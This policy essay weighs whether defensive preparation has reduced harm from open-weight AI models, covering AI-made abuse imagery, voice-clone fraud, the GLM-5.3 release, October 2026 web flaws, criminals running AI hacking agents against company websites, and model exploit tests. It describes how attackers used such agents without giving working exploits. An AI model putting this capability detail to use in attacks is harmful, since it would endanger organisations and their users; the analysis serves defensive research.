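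Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) relays a count of three successful federal prosecutions by July, all of men who had targeted several women. It is less clear whether prosecutors will take a case with one victim and one image, which is probably more common.

### Helping victims and finding children in danger

Victims can act without waiting for a court, and even before an image appears online. NCMEC's service for minors, also called Take It Down, and StopNCII, which serves adults, create a hash of the image on the victim's own device and send only the hash to participating platforms. In the UK, IWF and the helpline Childline run a similar service called Report Remove. It received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the safeguarding body ESCB. Some of the increase may be because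 more children know about the service.

Frightened people are easy to exploit, so governments need to advertise the free services. In October 2026 the FTC (2026) persuaded a court to halt Digital Forensics, a firm that sold help to people being blackmailed with intimate images. Money Talks News' *Young Men Were Sextorted* reports the FTC's allegation that the firm took more than $60 million in three years, charging $1,499 to $20,000 for services it often didn't deliver.

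Police have to decide which images might show a child who is in danger now. They can set aside known pictures with hash matching, but a realistic fake looks like evidence of new abuse. Treating it as real may mean spending days looking for a crime scene that doesn't exist, while dismissing a real photograph as a fake can leave a child with an abuser. Experts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) can often recognise a fake only because they know the victim and know the event never happened.

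Investigating an AI-made abuse image can also lead police to a real child who needs help. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims of such images identified in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender had direct access to the child. Police therefore can't ignore an image even when they are sure it is AI-made. More detailed reports would save them time. In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it told NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would lack the details needed to act on them.

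### Fraud controls that don't depend on spotting AI

Open-weight voice models can imitate someone from a short recording, and people often fail to notice the imitation. In a 2023 experiment at University College London, listeners recognised artificial speech only 73 per cent of the time, even though they knew to expect it. Requiring more than a convincing voice to transfer money is more reliable than depending on people to detect fakes.

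In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the finance chief and several colleagues were all fakes. A call-back check would have required the employee to hang up and ring the finance chief on a number from the company's own directory. The check works equally well against a human impressionist, as long as the number doesn't come from the caller. A family can do the same when a grandchild seems to be calling for bail money. Banks should stop accepting a customer's voice as a password.

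Little measured evidence supports call-back checks, but some supports stopping payments. In 2024 the FBI's recovery team tried to stop about $848 million in fraudulent transfers and froze $562 million, or 66 per cent. Victims had reported these cases quickly, so the rate for all fraud would be much lower. Delaying payments gives more victims time to notice the fraud. If a victim notices after 20 hours, an instant payment has probably gone through several accounts, but the bank can still cancel a payment that it is holding for 24 hours.

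Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. They have also had to refund most victims tricked into sending money, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives the receiving bank a reason to close criminals' accounts.

The results so far are mixed. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted 20 per cent fewer such cases in 2024 than in 2023, but losses fell by only 2 per cent, to about £451 million. The new rules weren't in force for most of 2024, so they can't explain much of either fall. In the first half of 2025 losses were 12 per cent higher than a year earlier, though they might have risen more without the rules. The figures don't separate scams that used AI from the rest.

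Platforms can also stop scams before victims see them. An advertisement with a cloned celebrity does little damage if the platform refuses to sell space to advertisers whose identity it can't verify. In September 2026 the FTC asked for comments on whether to update its impersonation rule to cover how platforms optimise advertisements, Newsroom America reports.

### What earlier preparation would have changed

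The best opportunity to keep Stable Diffusion from generating child abuse images came before its release. In December 2023 Stanford researchers found more than 1,000 confirmed child abuse images through links in LAION-5B, the dataset from which Stability AI had drawn its training data. They found many of them by hash matching, which the developers could have used in 2022 to find and remove such images. The developers would also have had to remove sexual images of adults, because a model trained on both those and ordinary images of children can combine the two.

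Stability AI filtered out sexual images for Stable Diffusion 2, which it released in November 2022. But many users kept the older version, and others could train the newer one further. Runway, which had published version 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024, long after people had copied it. If a developer filters its first release, users have no unfiltered version to go back to.

Earlier laws and rules would have helped people whose images appeared on public sites. The 48-hour removal duty took effect 45 months after Stable Diffusion's release, and Civitai allowed models of real people for more than two years. Hosting sites could have banned these models before users made thousands of them. These measures would not have affected an offender who already had the weights and shared images only in private.

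Defenders had a second chance with video. In July 2024 IWF reported the first fully synthetic abuse videos, which were still jerky and easy to recognise, and warned that they would improve. Developers of open video models could have filtered their training data and had outside experts test the models before release. The UK government has since moved to let bodies such as IWF test whether AI models can produce abuse material, which the law had made difficult. By the end of 2025, IWF's analysts no longer noticed irregularities in most AI-made material, apart from slight blurring and mistakes in scenes with several people.

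## Whether preparation has reduced harm

Preparation works if a model's release does less harm than it would have done had defenders not prepared. Nobody can observe how much harm the release would have done without preparation, so people often compare harm before and after a release instead. That comparison mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the defences.

The harm from one kind of attack is roughly:

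harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose criminals try to break into hospitals 1,000 times a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs $1 million. A developer then publishes a model that triples the number of attempts, while faster patching halves the chance that each one succeeds.

| | Attempts | Chance of success | Successes | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
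| Before the release | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | $100 million |
| After the release, with preparation | 3,000 | 5% | 150 | $150 million |
| After the release, without preparation | 3,000 | 10% | 300 | $300 million |

Suppose hospitals' losses rise from $100 million to $150 million, but would have reached $300 million without preparation. A critic of open release could correctly point to the $50 million increase, and a supporter of preparation to the $150 million avoided. Similarly, the rise in AI-made abuse videos doesn't prove that the defences against them failed, because the number might have risen more without those defences.

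The three factors also affect each other. Better defences may discourage attackers or send them to weaker targets, in which case protecting one hospital shifts the harm to another. Defensive measures can also cause harm themselves. According to IBTimes UK's *'Black October' Alert*, some government agencies took their websites offline in October 2026 while they checked for newly announced flaws, so users lost the service whether or not anyone had attacked it.

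### After the release of GLM-5.3

On 17 August 2026, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned that open-weight models with near-leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. OpenAI sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's.

By early October the weights had been public for more than a month, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought such warnings were turning out wrong. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, yet there was little public evidence of any great change. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the Mythos weights had leaked in April. He did expect security incidents to increase faster, but not to jump suddenly.

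Lambert called the other side's view a falsifiable prediction and later collected examples of it from April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals, and Anthropic had written that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe". Neither statement included a number or a date, so one quiet month could be evidence against only the most extreme reading. Brockman's warning is even harder to test against Lambert's view, because both men expected an acceleration.

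A month was also too short to judge the harm. One hacker had been using AI agents to break into company websites since 25 September, and several South Korean banks were attacked at about the same time, but the public learned about both only later. Preparation might also explain the low reported harm, since Anthropic's partners had had more than four months to repair their software with Mythos Preview. Harm would be low if the model were harmless, if attackers hadn't yet learned to use it, or if defenders had prepared well.

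Lambert reconsidered his argument on 30 October, after a run of critical flaws and break-ins. He largely stood by it but said he was nervous about it and was no security expert. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive change that the whole software industry would have to make, and he gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder, which had happened, and public infrastructure going down, which had not. He added that an exploit, such as the one Epoch AI built for Firefox, is only one step towards harm.

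### What attackers did with the October flaws

Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* describes what happened after each of the main announcements. PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language used by roughly 70 per cent of websites. Brotli is a compression format that many web servers use, and GitLab is a platform for storing and building software.

| Problem | Fixed or blocked | Known attacks by the end of October |
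| --- | --- | --- |
| PHP2Shell | 21 October | Widespread attempts, and 24 firewalls taken over in one campaign |
| Brotli | 21 October | The US agency CISA cited evidence of exploitation, but few details are public |
| Plex home media servers | Early August | Criminals installed programs that mine cryptocurrency; nobody has published a count |
| GitLab, newer flaw | 21 October | None reported |
| GitLab, older flaw | 12 October | Attempts, including one against the Alpine Linux project |
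| eMudhra certificate keys | 17 October | None confirmed |

Attempts were far more common than successes. The network company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and eventually millions, according to Hindustan Times' *The internet is under attack, and we have very few answers*. In its own data, the security firm Wiz had not seen any complete break-ins through the flaws.

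The best-documented successes are the 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Dream Research, the firm that discovered the campaign, found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attacker's server but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

Defenders set off part of this wave themselves. Researchers found PHP2Shell with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol, under a programme meant to repair open-source software. Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that details of the exploit leaked well before the fix was ready, which started a race between attackers and website owners. So the surge in attempts isn't evidence that attackers had better models. But an attacker might have found the flaws anyway. Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the announcement, and Amazon doesn't know how that attacker got the details.

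Hacktron also tested why so few attempts succeeded. An exploit for PHP2Shell has to fit the exact build of PHP and the software around it, so an exploit that works on one server rarely works on another. In *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, Hacktron reports that it gave five models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to a different server.

| Model | Weights | Result | Time | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
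| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Closed | Broke in | 3 h 28 min | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Broke in | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | Succeeded on a local copy only | More than 20 h | $26 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | Never completed the first step | More than 18 h | $120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | Never completed the first step | More than 20 h | $4 |

The evaluation covered only one target, apparently with one run per model, and Moonshot had removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Still, the result weakens Lambert's argument, because it suggests that GLM-5.3 can't do some of the harder work that Anthropic's best models can. The release of GLM-5.3 therefore doesn't fully show what would have happened if the Mythos weights had leaked.

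The limited damage may have little to do with preparation. If breaking in through PHP2Shell takes a leading closed model, and providers monitor those models, many attackers lacked the means. That protection will disappear when an open-weight model can do the same. Hacktron's other explanation is that stolen data is hard to turn into money and hackers risk prison. Those deterrents would protect victims for longer.

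A flaw in Linux has followed a similar course so far. Anthropic reported that Claude had written a working exploit for it, and the researcher Marcus Hutchins counted about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported in early November that attackers were scanning for such servers but that nobody had seen mass exploitation. Two major Linux suppliers were still preparing their fixes at the end of October.

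### Attacks that used open-weight models

The most detailed case is the campaign that began on 25 September. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge searched the internet for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source tool for running AI agents, and found about two dozen that criminals were using. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* carries the Reuters account of the most active copy. The hacker using it gave the agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions. The agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded with more than 100, including those of the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins.

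A successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the whole campaign cost $5,000, or about $50 per success. In the formula, the number of attempts is about 1,200 and the chance of success is 8 per cent, but the damage is unknown. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took, and Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information.

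The agents seem to have run on both DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code, though TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that this is very hard to determine. If both were involved, the case is evidence against the safeguards on closed models as well.

In another campaign, an attacker called knaithe used DeepSeek to choose targets, find tools and start attacks without human help, according to Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team. The security firm Deepwatch reports that the fully automated attacks stalled at login barriers. The attacker then took over manually and used what the model had found to steal data. The model evidently reduced the attacker's work, but ordinary access controls stopped it when it was working alone.

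These cases and the South Korean bank break-ins show that attackers use open-weight models and that some of those attacks succeed. But no public report seems to connect an attack to GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek's models would have been available without Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3. The cases are therefore poor evidence about what that release added.

The lack of reports about GLM-5.3 is only slightly reassuring, because outsiders can rarely tell which model an attacker used. Fagerland could watch the Cairn campaign only because the hacker had left the control panel open to the internet.

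### Why a steady share can mean more attacks

The security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 newly recorded software flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of them, and Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that this share has stayed stable.

If the share of flaws that are exploited stays the same, the number exploited still rises with the total: 1.4 per cent of 50,000 flaws is 700, and 1.4 per cent of 100,000 is 1,400. VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones by mid-November 2026, 54 per cent more than the 884 that Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reported for all of 2025. Additions to CISA's shorter list rose at a similar rate. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026*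 (2026) counted 324 by 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025.

Most of the increase seems to have come since the summer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports nearly 500 for the first half of 2026, or about 83 a month. That leaves roughly 860 for the next four and a half months, or about 190 a month. GLM-5.3 was released during that period, but thousands of flaws that defenders had found with closed models also became public, and VulnCheck may have been looking harder. These figures don't show how much each of these contributed to the increase.

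The number of exploited flaws also doesn't measure the number of attacks, because attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against 100,000. If they use each flaw about as widely as before, twice as many exploited flaws means twice as many attacks. But a criminal group with limited time might switch between more flaws without attacking more often. Even then, defenders are worse off because they have more fixes to install. A hospital whose staff can install 700 urgent fixes in a year has to leave 700 waiting when there are 1,400.

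Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck drew a more hopeful conclusion from data for the first half of the year. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI, or 1.3 per cent, about the same share as for other flaws. He thought the leading models were so far more likely to help defenders. But his data end before the release of GLM-5.3, and they mostly cover flaws that defenders reported, since attackers don't claim credit for the flaws they find with AI.

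Decoy servers give a better count of attempts because they stay online and nobody has to report an attack. Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026) reports that attempts to steal passwords and keys from VulnCheck's decoys rose from about 17,000 in July to 99,000 in October. But 68,000 of the October attempts used the same flaw in a web development tool. Without those, October's total would be 31,000, less than double July's. Decoys can't measure how often the same attempts succeed against real, defended systems.

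### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that wide access to hacking models helps defenders more than attackers, because there are far more defenders and they have far more computing power. Defenders also control the software, so they can check it with AI before they release it, whereas attackers have to wait for the finished product.

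Saxe adds that a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it wants, so a better model gives it little new ability. He argues that defenders have more to gain, and a strong reason to adopt AI quickly, because they are losing. He also notes that AI has been able to write convincing scam messages for years without transforming crime.

He therefore wants closed models with strong hacking skills to be widely available, with monitoring to catch abuse. He also argues for publishing more American model weights, but for a different reason. He accepts that this would give attackers more capability, but he worries more about Western companies running their servers on models under Chinese influence. Even if he is right about that, it isn't a reason to think open release reduces hacking.

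In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe considers the danger significant and lists what attackers gain from open-weight models, including help writing malicious software, private searches for unknown flaws, and long-running romance and investment scams that need little human work.

The opposing case starts from the fact that a defender has to close every gap, because an attacker needs only one. For PHP2Shell, Hacktron cites Wiz's finding that the number of exposed vulnerable machines fell by about 67 per cent in the first week, but that nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one. If each machine independently has a two in three chance of being repaired, an organisation with three of them will repair all three only about 30 per cent of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3).

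Defenders also adopt new tools and fixes slowly. When PHP2Shell became public, 73 per cent of PHP installations were running versions that no longer got updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. The foundation that maintains the language had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Alpine Linux, though a technically skilled project, installed the wrong version of GitLab before it was attacked, and its next update didn't fix the vulnerability either, because Alpine used its own copy of a component that GitLab had repaired. Saxe's point that defenders control their software applies to PHP's maintainers, but not to a hospital whose supplier built PHP into a product years ago.

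Much of the disagreement is about facts that somebody could measure:

| Question | Saxe's case | Opposing case | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much do attackers gain? | Little, since skilled teams could already get in | A lot, since one person can now attack hundreds of companies | More than 100 break-ins for about $5,000, by a hacker of unknown skill |
| How fast do defenders respond? | Faster, because AI helps them and they are losing | Still too slowly, because installation takes people and time | Nearly half of the affected organisations were still exposed to PHP2Shell after a week |
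| Who finds flaws first? | Defenders, who have more people and computers | Attackers need to be first only occasionally | Defenders found PHP2Shell, but somebody tried to use it before the announcement |
| What holds attackers back? | Mostly things other than access to AI | The limits of the models they can get | Open-weight models failed Hacktron's test, but only on one target |

Saxe is probably right about companies such as browser makers, which write their own code and can update it on users' machines. The opposing argument fits organisations that depend on other people's software and have few staff. Defenders could be winning on average across both groups while clinics and small towns suffer more attacks than before.

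### Evidence from patch deadlines and warnings

Better evidence comes from ordinary security practice, where some organisations had to prepare and others didn't. In November 2021 CISA began publishing a list of flaws that attackers were known to be using. It ordered US federal agencies to fix each one by a deadline, usually either two to three weeks or six months away. Other organisations could read the list but didn't have to act on it.

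*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used internet scans of more than a million organisations to compare federal agencies with other organisations. On average, organisations fixed only 40 per cent of the listed flaws by the deadline. Federal agencies were 63 per cent more likely to meet it, which suggests a rate of about 65 per cent. They did better even though, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, the order didn't penalise agencies for being late.

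Organisations fixed half of the flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog within 175 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. That gap doesn't measure the catalog's effect, because known attacks and press coverage would have sped up fixes anyway. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* reports that organisations fixed critical flaws in the catalog 2.6 times faster than other critical flaws, but medium-severity ones hardly any faster.

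The comparison between agencies and other organisations is more useful, though agencies may have had bigger security teams to begin with. Edwards's employer, Bitsight, sells security ratings. Its scans covered only about a fifth of the list and mostly detected machines connected to the internet.

Faster patching also reduces harm by less than it first appears, because many attacks happen before the deadline. Suppose 100 machines have a listed flaw, and a duty to act cuts the number still vulnerable after the deadline from 60 to 35. Later break-ins would fall by about 42 per cent, but if half of all break-ins happen before the deadline, the total would fall by only 21 per cent. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, which explains the original order, says that attackers used 42 per cent of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and 75 per cent within 28 days.

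CISA also warns individual organisations when a tip suggests that a ransomware gang has got into their network but hasn't locked their files yet. It sent more than 1,200 of these warnings in 2023. The warnings are promising because they come just before most of the damage, but counting them doesn't measure how many attacks victims stopped.

A related programme warns owners of internet-facing devices about flaws that ransomware gangs use. In 2023 it sent 1,754 warnings, and owners then repaired, shielded or disconnected 852 (49 per cent) of the devices. Some owners would have done so without a warning. Since half of all listed flaws disappear within 175 days, the result is impressive only if the owners acted much sooner.

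A June 2026 order from CISA may produce better evidence. It replaced the old deadlines with risk-based ones, partly because AI may leave defenders less time (CISA, 2026). Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, reports that agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and 180 days, until 7 December, to prepare for the new deadlines. In some cases they must also check whether an attacker got in before the fix. Those checks could provide a count of break-ins, which the earlier studies lack.

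### How strong each kind of evidence is

The grades below rate only how well the evidence shows whether preparation has reduced harm from open-weight models. Evidence with a low grade can still be good evidence on other questions.

| Evidence | What it measures | Grade | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No catastrophe after GLM-5.3 | Damage, very roughly | Very weak | A way to tell good defences from weak attackers |
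| Decoys and Cloudflare's counts | Attempts | Very weak, though good for attempts | Successes and damage |
| Lists of exploited flaws | The variety of attacks | Weak | The number of victims |
| The Cairn records | Attempts and successes | Weak, though strong proof that such attacks work | A typical sample, and the defences at each site |
| Hacktron's test and the Firefox experiment | What a model can do | Weak | Real attackers and defenders who respond |
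| CISA's warnings | Action after a warning | Weak to moderate | A similar group that got no warning |
| CISA's deadlines | Speed of patching | Moderate | Break-ins, and attacks that used open-weight models |

The Hugging Face case is weak evidence because it is a single incident and involved attacks by closed models. Nothing in the table deserves a high grade, because no study has measured the harm to prepared and unprepared organisations from the same model release.

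### Studies that could measure an effect

A study could test whether preparation reduces harm by comparing prepared and unprepared organisations, because an open release exposes both to the same model on the same day. The effect of the release itself is hard to measure because there is no unexposed group for comparison.

The best study design would phase in the preparation by lottery. Suppose a government wants to pay for a security provider for 1,800 clinics but has money for only half of them this year. It draws the first 900 at random and adds the others next year. Any large difference in break-ins between the two groups during the first year is probably due to the provider. Nobody loses anything, since the government couldn't have helped all the clinics immediately.

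The trial has to be large because serious break-ins are rare. For the usual standards (an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm), the number of clinics needed in each group is about:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the yearly chance of a break-in without the provider and p₂ is the chance with it. If the provider cuts the chance from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent, n is about 900. With only 150 clinics in each group, the expected yearly totals would be seven or eight break-ins without the provider and three or four with it, and luck could easily produce that difference.

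Attackers who move to weaker targets could make the provider look more effective than it is. Suppose break-ins fall to 2.5 per cent among protected clinics and rise to 7.5 per cent among the others because the same criminals switched to unprotected clinics. The trial would find a two-thirds reduction even though the total number of break-ins hadn't changed. Researchers could check for this by also following clinics in regions where no clinic uses the provider yet.

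The same method would suit early access to a model. A developer with more suitable applicants than places could choose among them by lottery, then compare those who got access with those who didn't, counting the serious flaws each group had fixed by release day and the break-ins each suffered afterwards. Large technology companies are too few and too different from each other for this, but it could work with hospitals and open-source projects because there are thousands of them.

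Where a lottery isn't possible, researchers can compare changes across sectors. Suppose break-ins at federal agencies fall from 40 to 36 a year under CISA's new order, while those at similar state agencies rise from 40 to 60. The estimated effect is (36 − 40) − (60 − 40) = −24, or 24 fewer break-ins a year than if federal agencies had seen the same increase as state agencies. This assumes that break-ins would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the order, which is doubtful if foreign spies prefer federal targets.

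The new order also makes federal agencies look harder for intruders, so they may find more even if fewer get in. The researchers should therefore count something that gets noticed however hard agencies look, such as days of lost service. They also can't use cloud companies that sell to the government as a comparison group, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves those companies, is imposing matching rules by the same date, 7 December.

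Researchers could do a smaller study now with the records from Cairn. They usually learn only about attacks that succeed, but these records also include about 1,100 sites that the agents failed to enter. If those sites were more likely to have recent updates, a filter or an extra login step than the sites the agents entered, that would be direct evidence about which defences work against AI agents. It would not be proof, because companies that install updates promptly tend to be more careful in other ways.

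People on both sides could also make their predictions precise before the next major open release. For example, Brockman and Lambert could each estimate how many hospitals will turn patients away because of a cyberattack in the six months after the release. The actual number could prove either estimate wrong, but it wouldn't show how much preparation had helped.
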